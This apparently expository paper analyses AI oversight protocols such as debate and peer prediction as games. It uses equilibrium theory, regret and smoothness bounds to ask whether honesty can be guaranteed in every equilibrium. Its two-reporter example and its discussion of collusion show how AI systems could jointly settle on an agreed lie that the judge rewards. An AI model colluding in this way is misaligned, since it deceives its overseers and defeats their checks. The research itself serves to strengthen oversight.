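# Bounding worst-case honesty over all equilibria of an AI oversight protocol

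## Oversight protocols as games, and the equilibria training can reach

An oversight protocol is a set of rules by which a limited judge, with help from AI systems, evaluates and rewards AI answers that the judge could not check alone. Developers need such rules because they train models by rewarding some outputs over others, which works only if someone can tell which outputs deserve the reward. Once a model writes code or research that its supervisors cannot fully follow, they start to reward what looks right to them. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe it as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skills and time.

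Many of the proposed protocols are games, because two or more AI systems earn rewards that depend on one another's behaviour. Designers typically prove that the game has an honest equilibrium, meaning honest play from which no player would gain by deviating alone. But games often have several equilibria, and training may settle in a dishonest one. A stronger guarantee would set a minimum level of honesty for every equilibrium that training could reach. Game theorists have proved such bounds for welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs, using an inequality on payoffs called smoothness. No published theorem appears to give such a bound for honesty, and it is not obvious what payoffs one would require.

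### Debate

Much of the theory concerns debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. The game is zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss. (In a general-sum game, payoffs may align in part.)

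Their running example is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, without surveying every possible destination. If both sides argued as well as they could, the result on that line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

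In theory, this lets a weak judge decide much harder problems. A judge that runs in polynomial time can decide problems in the class NP by checking one proposed answer, and problems in PSPACE by judging a debate played optimally. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and is believed to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

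"AI safety via debate" bases its proposal on a central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The paper describes three further hopes if the claim holds. The first is that in *all* Nash equilibria of the game, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, can approximately find such equilibria. The third is that debaters at equilibrium are about as strong as AI systems trained with no safety measures. The first hope is already the strong version of the guarantee, since it covers every equilibrium, but the paper does not prove it.

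### Players, strategies and payoffs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the game precisely in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Nature draws a question $x$ from a distribution $\mu$, and player $A$ claims an answer. $A$ and the other player, $B$, then exchange messages, and a verifier $V$ turns the transcript into a number between $-1$ and $1$. $A$'s payoff is that number, and $B$'s is the negative of that number.

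A strategy in this game is a policy, a function that determines what the player says on every question and after every possible exchange. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the strategy set as all language models of a given architecture and size, so choosing a strategy means choosing a complete set of weights. "Always answer correctly and follow the protocol" is one strategy, and "answer correctly except on questions about security flaws" is another. A strategy's payoff is an average over the questions in $\mu$, so a policy that lies on one question in a thousand can score almost the same as the honest policy.

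The judge is not one of the players. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) recommends treating the judge as a parameter that fixes the payoffs, which is natural when the judge is a person with fixed instructions or a frozen model. A judge model that learns from its own rewards would be a third player, and this would change the analysis.

In general, let player $i$ choose $s_i$ from a finite set $S_i$. Write $s$ for the combined choice of all players, $s_{-i}$ for the choices of everyone except $i$, and $u_i(s)$ for $i$'s payoff. Let $\sigma$ be a probability distribution over combined choices.

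### Five kinds of equilibrium

The definitions below follow Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, except where another source appears.

In a **Nash equilibrium** the players randomise independently of one another, and for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[u_i(s)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[u_i(s_i', s_{-i})]. \qquad (1)$$

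A **correlated equilibrium** drops the independence. Imagine a mediator who draws $s$ from $\sigma$ and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing the advice:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[u_i(s)\mid s_i] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}[u_i(s_i', s_{-i})\mid s_i] \qquad (2)$$

for every $i$, every recommendation $s_i$ that can occur and every $s_i'$. A traffic light is the standard example. Each driver sees only one colour, and obeying it is the best reply to a driver who also obeys.

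A **coarse correlated equilibrium** (CCE) is a distribution $\sigma$, correlated or not, that satisfies (1). A player must decide whether to deviate before hearing any advice, and can deviate only by playing one fixed strategy throughout. An **ε-CCE** satisfies (1) with $\varepsilon$ subtracted from the right-hand side, so no such deviation gains more than $\varepsilon$.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so a player learns nothing about the others' recommendations from its own. Every strategy it plays with positive probability is also a best reply, so (2) holds. Averaging (2) over the recommendations $s_i$ gives (1), the condition for a CCE.

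Both inclusions are strict. The traffic light is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the drivers' moves depend on each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses rock-paper-scissors to show that a CCE need not be a correlated equilibrium. Suppose the players land on rock-rock, paper-paper and scissors-scissors with probability one third each, so both earn 0. A player who instead always played the same move would face an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, and would still earn 0, so this is a CCE. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent also has rock and could win by playing paper, so it is not a correlated equilibrium. A floor on honesty that covers every CCE therefore covers every correlated and Nash equilibrium, but it must also hold for some rather odd patterns of play.

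In a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the follower will see it and respond as well as it can. This fits a training run in which one model trains to convergence against a frozen copy of the other before the other is updated again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their own equilibrium theorem for this concept. A strategy is **dominant** if it does at least as well as every alternative whatever the other players do, and strictly dominant if it always does better. A player with a dominant strategy can therefore choose it without predicting what the others will do.

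### Why low regret leads to a CCE

The CCE is a permissive concept, but it matters because players can reach it with much weaker learning than a Nash equilibrium would require. Ordinary learning rules cannot guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán describes a theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell showing that when each player adjusts using only its own payoffs and the play it observes, no smooth, memoryless rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game.

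Suppose the players meet for $T$ rounds and play $s^1,\dots,s^T$. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned on average by playing one fixed strategy throughout, with everyone else's moves unchanged:

$$R_i \;=\; \max_{s_i'}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(s_i', s^t_{-i}) \;-\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(s^t).$$

Now let $\bar\sigma$ be the time-average of play, the distribution that picks one of the $T$ rounds uniformly at random and returns what the players did in it. By construction, the second average is $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar\sigma}[u_i(s)]$, and the first, for each $s_i'$, is $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar\sigma}[u_i(s_i',s_{-i})]$. The statement "$R_i\le\varepsilon$ for every player" is therefore

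$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar\sigma}[u_i(s)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar\sigma}[u_i(s_i',s_{-i})]-\varepsilon \qquad\text{for all } i \text{ and } s_i',$$

which is the definition of an ε-CCE. The argument works in both directions and assumes nothing about how the players learn. Anyone who could measure regret in a training run would know at once how close the run came to a CCE.

Roughgarden describes an algorithm with guaranteed low regret, exponential weights, which plays each strategy with a probability that grows exponentially with its past success. With $m$ strategies per player, it brings regret below $\varepsilon$ after a number of rounds proportional to $(\log m)/\varepsilon^2$. If each setting of a language model's weights counts as a strategy, a network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ strategies. Then $\log m$ is about $10^{10}$, and $\varepsilon=0.1$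 would take on the order of $10^{12}$ rounds. The algorithm would also have to keep a running score for every setting. Nobody trains models this way, and whether gradient-based training achieves low regret is an empirical question.

The distribution $\bar\sigma$ describes the whole history of play, which matters for safety because developers usually deploy the last checkpoint. Garrido-Merchán stresses that in zero-sum games the average can converge while the latest policies keep cycling. A bound on honesty in every ε-CCE would therefore limit how often the models were dishonest during training, but applying it to the final model would take a further argument.

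### The two-reporter game

A small game shows what can go wrong. Two AI systems both know the answer to a question that the judge cannot check. They also share a convention for giving a false answer, such as swapping yes and no. Each reports either the truth or this false answer, which we can call the agreed lie. The judge gives each system a reward of 1 if the reports match and 0 otherwise.

| | Second reporter: truth | Second reporter: lie |
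|---|---|---|
| **First reporter: truth** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First reporter: lie** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both reporters tell the truth, each earns 1, and a reporter who switches alone earns 0, so all-truth is a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs, including the 0 for switching alone, are the same if both tell the agreed lie, so all-lie is also a Nash equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each reporter flips a fair coin to choose between the truth and the lie, and earns one half on average.

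The full set of CCEs takes a few lines to work out from the definition. Write $p_{TT}, p_{TL}, p_{LT}, p_{LL}$ for the probabilities of the four outcomes, the first letter standing for the first reporter. Each reporter earns $p_{TT}+p_{LL}$. If the first reporter always told the truth, it would earn the probability that the second does, $p_{TT}+p_{LT}$, so (1) requires $p_{LL}\ge p_{LT}$. The other three deviations give three similar conditions, and together they say

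$$\min(p_{TT},\,p_{LL}) \;\ge\; \max(p_{TL},\,p_{LT}).$$

Any mixture of all-truth and all-lie meets the condition, because both probabilities on the right are then zero. The share of truthful reports can take any value from 0 to 1, so the highest lower bound that holds in every CCE is zero.

Learning doesn't rule out lying. If both systems lie in every round of training, each earns 1 every time, no fixed strategy could have earned more, and regret is exactly zero. There is also no reason to expect the truthful convention to form first. The payoffs stay the same if truth and lie are swapped, so a learning rule that starts from even odds and treats the two labels alike is as likely to end in all-lie as in all-truth. Any bias towards truth has to come from outside the payoffs, for instance from habits the models bring from earlier training.

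This game is related to a published scheme called output agreement, which collects judgements that nobody can verify. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses the scheme. Agents earn a payment when their reports match, and truth-telling is an equilibrium as long as each agent's observation is the one the other agent most likely made too. But agents who all submit the same report, regardless of what they saw, collect the maximum payment.

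More refined schemes, called peer prediction, score a report by how well it predicts what others report, but they have the same problem. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that truth-telling is a strict Nash equilibrium of the basic mechanism but typically not the one that pays most. The paper modifies the mechanism so that, in general, truth-telling pays more than any other equilibrium. This gives agents a reason to prefer truth-telling if they can choose together, but the other equilibria remain. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves a limit for a large class of mechanisms that do not know the agents' shared prior beliefs. In these mechanisms, truth-telling can never pay strictly more than certain equilibria that generalize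 the agreed lie, in which agents agree to relabel what they saw and then report the new labels faithfully.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Each participant is scored by how much, on average, reading its answer raises the log-probability that an "expert" model gives to another participant's answer. A theorem from earlier work on peer prediction shows that when agents share a common prior, honest reporting by all is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. Other equilibria can still tie with it, and relabelling produces such a tie. When the experts report honest probabilities, the expected score is the mutual information between two answers, which does not change if everyone swaps labels one-for-one and the experts have learned the swap. The paper's new theorem drops the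 common prior and shows that with enough participants and experts, all drawn from one population, honest reporting is very probably still an approximate equilibrium, which is again a claim that an honest equilibrium exists.

Their experiments are encouraging within these limits. After they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, training on peer prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with an expert of only 135 million parameters. But the scores came from four copies of a model, and the researchers had told only one copy to deceive, so honest answers were the prevailing convention from the start. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems address deception by one party acting alone and leave collusion as an open problem.

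### Existence, all equilibria, dominance

"Honesty is an equilibrium" can mean three different things, and only the first is true in the two-reporter game. The first is that an honest equilibrium exists, which is true because all-truth is one. The second is that every equilibrium is honest, which is false because all-lie is also an equilibrium. The third is that honesty is dominant, which is false because a reporter whose partner lies earns 0 by telling the truth and 1 by lying.

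Strict dominance is the strongest of these. If honesty is strictly dominant for every player, then every CCE is honest. If some player were dishonest with positive probability, switching to always playing the honest strategy would raise its payoff in those cases and change nothing in the rest, which contradicts (1).

Honesty in every equilibrium does not imply that honesty is dominant. We can change the two-reporter game so that the first reporter earns 1 for the truth and 0 for a lie, whatever the second does, while the second still earns 1 for a match. The first reporter then tells the truth in every CCE, so the second must also tell the truth to earn 1. Every equilibrium is honest, but honesty is not dominant for the second reporter, who would do better to lie if the first one lied. A guarantee over all equilibria is therefore worth pursuing separately, because it can hold for protocols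 in which honesty is not dominant.

Weak dominance, where honesty never does worse and sometimes does better, does not rule out dishonest equilibria. Suppose two reporters each earn 1 if both tell the truth and 0 otherwise. Truth is weakly dominant, but both lying is still an equilibrium, because a reporter who alone tells the truth also earns 0. Any protocol said to have a dominant strategy is worth checking for such ties. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate protocol with worst-case guarantees for a dominant-strategy equilibrium. How far those guarantees extend to all CCEs depends on how much a dishonest debater loses.

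Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the all-equilibria standard explicitly in Section 4 of their paper, where a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium of its game leads $A$ to answer almost all questions correctly. Buhl and colleagues build the same requirement into their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. Its claims include that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium and, separately, that the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases in such equilibria. Proving that a good equilibrium exists supports neither claim. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a further problem for the first claim, which is that the honest side may have a winning strategy that no learner can find. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, lists the robustness of alignment proposals to different equilibrium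 concepts among its questions for outside researchers.

Smoothness arguments already give bounds that hold for every CCE, but they bound welfare. In the two-reporter game, the all-lie outcome has a welfare of 2, the highest the game allows, so no bound on welfare can rule it out.

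## Smoothness and the robust price of anarchy

The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium of a game with the best outcome a central planner could impose. In games with costs, it is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so it is at least 1. In games with payoffs, it is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible welfare, so it is at most 1, though some papers invert this ratio. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999. A bound on it applies to every equilibrium, as an honesty guarantee would also have to.

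Roughgarden's (2016) lecture *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* illustrates the idea with two drivers who share a small road network. The upper route has a road that costs each user $2x$, where $x$ is the number of drivers on it, followed by a road that costs 12. The lower route has a road that costs 5, followed by one that costs $5x$. A free shortcut joins the two midpoints, so a driver can also take the $2x$ road and then the $5x$ road. The total cost is lowest when one driver takes the upper route and the other takes the lower, at costs of 14 and 10, or 24 in total. But the shortcut minimizes each driver's own cost whatever the other one does. Both therefore take it, at a cost of 14 each, and the price of anarchy is 28/24, or 7/6.

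### Why a bound for Nash equilibria alone is fragile

A bound on Nash equilibria is informative only if the players reach one. Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium, where nobody randomises. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but it can be very hard to find. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, notes that the number of queries needed to compute even an approximate one grows exponentially with the number of players.

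The bound can also get worse as the set of equilibria grows. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) describes a game in which four players each choose one of six resources, and each player's cost is the number of players on the chosen resource. In every pure Nash equilibrium the players choose different resources and each has a cost of 1, which is optimal, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose a resource uniformly at random. Each player then shares a resource with 0.5 other players on average, so the expected cost is 1.5. An analysis of only the pure equilibria would miss this 50% increase.

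For training runs with low regret, the relevant set is the still larger set of CCEs. In a large family of games, bounds over this set are no weaker or harder to prove than bounds over the smaller sets of equilibria.

### The smoothness inequality

Take a game with $k$ players and write $W(s)=\sum_i u_i(s)$ for its welfare. The game is **(λ, μ)-smooth** if, for every two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda\, W(s^*) - \mu\, W(s). \qquad (3)$$

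The left-hand side is a sum of $k$ payoffs, each from a different outcome. The $i$-th term is player $i$'s payoff when $i$ switches to its part of $s^*$ and everyone else keeps playing $s$. In a smooth game, this sum is large whenever $s^*$ has high welfare and $s$ has low welfare. This means that a player who follows a good plan alone still gets a reasonably high payoff, unless welfare is already high.

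For costs $C_i$ with total $C(s)=\sum_i C_i(s)$, the inequality runs the other way:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s), \qquad \mu<1. \qquad (4)$$

Now let $s$ be a pure Nash equilibrium and $s^*$ an outcome with the highest possible welfare. Then

$$W(s) \;=\; \sum_i u_i(s) \;\ge\; \sum_i u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda\, W(s^*) - \mu\, W(s).$$

The equality is the definition of welfare. The middle step uses the equilibrium condition once per player: $i$ does not gain by switching to $s_i^*$. The last step is smoothness. Moving $\mu W(s)$ to the left and dividing by $1+\mu$ (which must be positive) gives

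$$W(s) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\, W(s^*).$$

The same steps for costs give $C(s)\le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*)$.

A game can be smooth for many pairs (λ, μ), and some give better bounds than others. The **robust price of anarchy** is the best bound that these pairs attain or approach. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) points out that in some games no finite pair attains it, although pairs can come arbitrarily close.

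### The same proof for a coarse correlated equilibrium

Let $\sigma$ be any CCE. We can repeat the argument with averages over $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}[W(s)] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[u_i(s)] \;\ge\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}[u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})\Big] \;\ge\; \lambda\, W(s^*) - \mu\, \mathbb{E}[W(s)].$$

Rearranging gives the same factor, $\lambda/(1+\mu)$. Roughgarden first published this result in 2009 and calls it an extension theorem. Any bound proved for pure Nash equilibria using (3) automatically holds for mixed Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria and CCEs. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) restates this point.

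The proof still holds because the deviation $s_i^*$ is a single strategy taken from the optimal outcome, so it does not depend on what anyone plays in $s$. The first inequality is therefore condition (1), which every CCE satisfies. The second inequality still holds because smoothness applies at every outcome $s$, so it also applies on average over $\sigma$, however the players' strategies are correlated.

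A proof that lets the deviation depend on the equilibrium does not have this property. If player $i$ picks a reply suited to what the others are doing, that reply changes from one outcome to the next, and a player in a CCE may well gain from such replies, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

### What approximate equilibria lose

In an ε-CCE, each player might gain up to $\varepsilon$ by switching, so the first inequality loses $\varepsilon$ for each of the $k$ players. The rest of the proof goes through and gives

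$$\mathbb{E}[W(s)] \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\, W(s^*) \;-\; \frac{k\,\varepsilon}{1+\mu}. \qquad (5)$$

The guarantee therefore gets worse gradually as $\varepsilon$ grows.

In *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015) state this bound directly for players who learn, with the sum of their average regrets in place of $k\varepsilon$. They prove that if all players use algorithms that give extra weight to the most recent rounds, the total loss in (5) after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Playing ten times as many rounds then cuts the loss by a factor of ten, while the guarantee for exponential weights improves only by a factor of about three.

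The bound depends only on the sum of the players' regrets, so one player's negative regret can offset another's positive regret. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (2024) describes a theorem of Nadav and Roughgarden that makes this precise. Smoothness bounds apply to every distribution in which players do not gain *on average across players* by switching to their strategies in $s^*$, and the best smoothness bound is exact for this set of distributions. Because this set is larger than the set of CCEs, the worst CCE of a particular game may be better than the bound given by its robust price of anarchy. Finding the exact value for the worst CCE requires a more general use of linear programming duality.

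This guarantee depends on low regret, and other natural ways of playing do not provide it. In best-response dynamics, players take turns switching to whatever is best against the others' current choices. Roughgarden reports a construction by Mirrokni and Vetta in which every CCE has at least half the optimal welfare, yet best-response play visits only outcomes with $1/k$ of the optimum. Anyone who trains one model at a time against a frozen opponent should therefore measure regret rather than assume it is low. Best-response dynamics do better in potential games, where a single function tracks what any player gains by deviating. Under mild conditions on that function, if the player with the most to gain always moves next, all but a limited number of rounds come close to the smoothness bound.

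### A worked example: congestion games

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route. The cost of a resource depends on its load, the number of players who use it. Suppose every resource $e$ has an affine cost $a_e x + b_e$, where $x$ is the load and $a_e,b_e\ge 0$. The two-driver network is one such game.

Take any two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$, with loads $x_e$ and $x_e^*$. We want to bound the left-hand side of (4). Exactly $x_e^*$ players have resource $e$ in their part of $s^*$. When one of them switches to it alone, it meets at most $x_e$ others there, so the load is at most $x_e+1$. Therefore

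$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \sum_e \big(a_e(x_e+1)+b_e\big)\,x_e^*.$$

We now need to separate $x_e^*$ from $x_e$. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that, for all whole numbers $y,z\ge 0$,

$$y(z+1)\;\le\;\tfrac53\,y^2+\tfrac13\,z^2. \qquad (6)$$

Multiplying by 3 and collecting terms turns the claim into $5y^2-3y(z+1)+z^2\ge 0$. For $y=0$ the left-hand side is $z^2$. For $y=1$ it is $(z-1)(z-2)$, which is negative only when $z$ is strictly between 1 and 2, and there is no whole number in that range. For $y\ge 2$ it is a quadratic in $z$ with discriminant $12y-11y^2<0$, so it is always positive.

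Applying (6) to each resource with $y=x_e^*$ and $z=x_e$, and using $b_e\ge0$ for the constant terms, we get

$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \tfrac53\,C(s^*)+\tfrac13\,C(s).$$

Every such game is therefore (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which gives a bound of $\frac{5/3}{1-1/3}=\frac52$. The average cost in a CCE is at most 5/2 times the optimum, no matter how the players' choices are correlated. The ratio in the two-driver network is 7/6, well below this bound.

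Roughgarden also extends the bound to approximate equilibria, in which no player can cut its cost by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. For affine congestion games, the bound is then $5(1+\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$ times the optimum. An error of 10% raises the bound from 2.5 to about 2.9, but the bound grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches 2.

### The bound is tight for congestion games

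Smoothness is a restricted method of proof, but no other method can prove a bound below 5/2 for pure Nash equilibria, as a three-player game shows. The game has six resources, $u_0,u_1,u_2,v_0,v_1,v_2$, and the cost of using each one equals its load. Player $i$ can use either the small set $\{u_i,v_i\}$ or the large set $\{u_{i+1},v_{i+1},v_{i+2}\}$, with indices taken modulo 3.

If every player uses its small set, no resource is shared and each player's cost is 2, for a total of 6. If every player uses its large set, each $u$ has one user and each $v$ has two, so each player's cost is $1+2+2=5$, for a total of 15. A player who alone switches back to its small set would join one other player on $u_i$ and two on $v_i$, so its cost would still be $2+3=5$. The large-set outcome is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium, and the ratio of its total cost to that of the small-set outcome is $15/6=5/2$.

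The values $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$ come from the same two kinds of resource. For the cost function $c(x)=x$, smoothness requires $y(z+1)\le\lambda y^2+\mu z^2$ for all whole-number loads $y$ and $z$. Each $u$ has $y=z=1$, which gives $\lambda+\mu\ge2$. Each $v$ has $y=1$ and $z=2$, which gives $\lambda+4\mu\ge3$. Both constraints hold with equality at $(\lambda,\mu)=(5/3,1/3)$, which minimises $\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

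Roughgarden turns this into a general theorem. For any set of non-negative, non-decreasing cost functions, the worst price of anarchy over pure Nash equilibria in congestion games that use those functions equals the best bound that smoothness can prove for all such games. He proves this by finding the constraints that determine the best λ and μ, then deriving from them the loads and cost functions of a worst-case game. So the worst-case price of anarchy is no higher over all CCEs than over pure Nash equilibria.

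The bound is tight for the class as a whole, but may not be tight for narrower classes. If all players choose one road from the same set of parallel roads with affine costs, the worst pure Nash equilibrium has 4/3 times the optimal cost. No smoothness argument can prove that bound, because some mixed equilibria of these games are worse. The constant also depends on how much one player can affect costs. When there are so many players that each has a negligible effect, the "+1" disappears from the calculation. *Learning in Games* (2016) gives the parameters (1, 1/4) for this case, so the bound falls to 4/3.

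### What the argument requires

The objective $W(s)$ must be tied to the sum of the players' payoffs, because the equilibrium condition concerns only payoffs and the proof starts by replacing $W(s)$ with their sum. $W(s)$ only has to be at least as large as the sum, so it can include, say, the revenue of a seller who isn't a player. A weighted sum also works. *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) gives each player a positive weight and states smoothness for the weighted total. Honesty generally has no such relation to the players' payoffs.

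Valid utility games, which Vetta introduced, use the looser condition. Firms choose where to build facilities, and $W(s)$ is the social value of all the locations built. Extra locations never reduce the value, but each adds less when more already exist. The rules pay each firm at least what its facilities add to $W$, while the payments together never exceed $W$. Now let the firms adopt their parts of $s^*$ one at a time. Each earns at least what its part adds to the others' facilities in $s$. That is at least what it would add if all the facilities in $s$, and those of the firms before it in $s^*$, were already standing. Summed over firms, these additions take the value from $W(s)$ up to at least $W(s^*)$, so

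$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\;\ge\;W(s^*)-W(s).$$

The game is (1, 1)-smooth, so every CCE has at least half the optimal welfare. The proof works because the designer ties each player's reward to its contribution to the objective.

Smoothness must also hold at every outcome $s$, including ones that no sensible player would choose. Network formation games often fail this test. Players pay for links, and all of them incur infinite cost if the network becomes disconnected. If one player switches to its part of an ideal network while the others keep their old links, the result may be disconnected. The left-hand side of (4) is then infinite, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the inequality. Researchers have still proved bounds for the pure Nash equilibria of such games by choosing deviations that depend on what the others play.

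The requirement on $s^*$ is weaker, since (3) needs to hold for only one optimal outcome, which the analyst can choose. Designers can also restrict the strategies players can use. Roughgarden (2014) gives an example in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* of a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One bidder values the item at 1 but bids 0, and the other values it at 0 but bids 1. The second bidder wins and pays nothing, and neither can gain by changing its bid. Welfare is 0 when it could have been 1. Forbidding bids above a bidder's own value removes this equilibrium and makes useful bounds possible.

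### When players have private information

So far, every player has known the whole game. In a game of incomplete information, each player also has a type, which is private information such as how much it values an item. All players know the distribution from which the types are drawn. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each player maximizes its expected payoff given its own type and the others' strategies.

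The best outcome depends on everyone's types, so player $i$ may not know its own part in it, which complicates the proof. Roughgarden solves this with a deviation that the player can carry out alone. The player samples types for the others from the known distribution, computes the best outcome for those types and its own, and plays its part in that outcome. If types are independent, the sampled types have the same distribution as the real ones, whatever the player's own type is, so the proof can swap the two and apply smoothness.

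The swap needs a stronger inequality than (3). Write $c^*(t)$ for the optimal actions when the types are $t$. For every two lists of types $t$ and $t'$, and all actions $a$ that are allowed under $t'$, the game must satisfy

$$\sum_i u_i\big(t_i;\,c_i^*(t),a_{-i}\big)\;\ge\;\lambda\,W(t;c^*(t))-\mu\,W(t';a).$$

With independent types, the expected welfare of every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is then at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ times the expected optimum. Affine routing games in which drivers have private origins and destinations meet the cost version of this condition, and their bound of 5/2 still holds.

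The theorem fails when types are correlated, sometimes severely. In Roughgarden's counterexample, $n$ drivers each choose a road, and a driver's delay equals the number of drivers on that road. Nature picks $\sqrt n$ roads that are open to everyone and gives each driver one private road. Drivers see their $\sqrt n+1$ options but cannot tell which is private. If they all took their private roads, each would have a delay of 1. But it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose at random, which puts nearly all of them on the shared roads. With 10,000 drivers, each has 101 options and an average delay of about 99. The ratio of equilibrium delay to optimal delay grows like $\sqrt n$, even though the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth.

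Later work finds the same divide between independent and correlated types for broader equilibrium concepts. *The power of mediators* (2025) studies valid utility games with private types and a coarse equilibrium concept similar to the CCE. Welfare is at least $(1-1/e)/2$ of the optimum, or about 32%, when types are independent. When they are correlated, the guarantee falls to the order of $1/\sqrt n$, which is tight. Fujii extends smoothness bounds to equilibria that players can learn by keeping a stronger form of regret low, again for independent types. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) proves a welfare bound for low-regret players who are matched at random from large populations to play a smooth mechanism.

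Types are usually correlated in AI oversight, where the players may be copies of one model or have learned from much the same data. Roughgarden shows that the bound still holds for correlated types if each player's part in the optimal outcome depends only on its own type, because the player then doesn't have to guess the others' types. His example is an auction for advertising slots, where each player deviates by bidding half of its own value. He states the theorem for Bayes-Nash equilibria, but the same proof covers every CCE of the game in which players choose whole policies, because a rule such as "bid half your value" is then one fixed strategy. "Report truthfully what you know" is a rule of the same kind, since a model can follow it without knowing what the other models know.

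## Measures of honesty to put in place of welfare

### Welfare is constant in debate

Suppose the winner of a debate earns 1 and the loser earns 0. Welfare is then 1 whether both debaters argue honestly, one lies and loses, or one lies and wins. The worst equilibrium has the same welfare as the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1, the best possible value. It would still be 1 if both debaters lied on every question.

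A protocol can have a perfect welfare guarantee and still be useless, as when the judge decides by flipping a coin. Each debater then earns one half on average whatever it says, so neither can gain by deviating. Every outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, including the one where both debaters always lie.

A useful bound has to apply to honesty directly. Counting honesty as part of welfare, much as auction theorists count the seller's revenue, doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting ratio also depends on the size of the prize. Let $H$ be a number from 0 to 1 that measures honesty, and set $W=1+H$, where the 1 is the winner's prize. With the coin-flipping judge, the worst equilibrium has $W=1$ and the best outcome has $W=2$, so the price of anarchy is 1/2. If the prize rises from 1 to 9, the ratio becomes 9/10, although the debaters in the worst equilibrium still never tell the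 truth.

### What smoothness still gives in constant-sum games

Anagnostides and Sandholm also call the price of anarchy trivial in constant-sum games, in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, but they find another use for the smoothness inequality. Let the payoffs always sum to $V$. Setting $\lambda=1+\mu$ in (3) makes the right-hand side $(1+\mu)V-\mu V=V$, so the condition becomes

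$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\;\ge\;V\qquad\text{for every } s. \qquad (7)$$

The players earn a total of $V$ at $s$. Condition (7) therefore means that if we add up what each player would gain or lose by switching alone to its part of $s^*$, the total is never negative.

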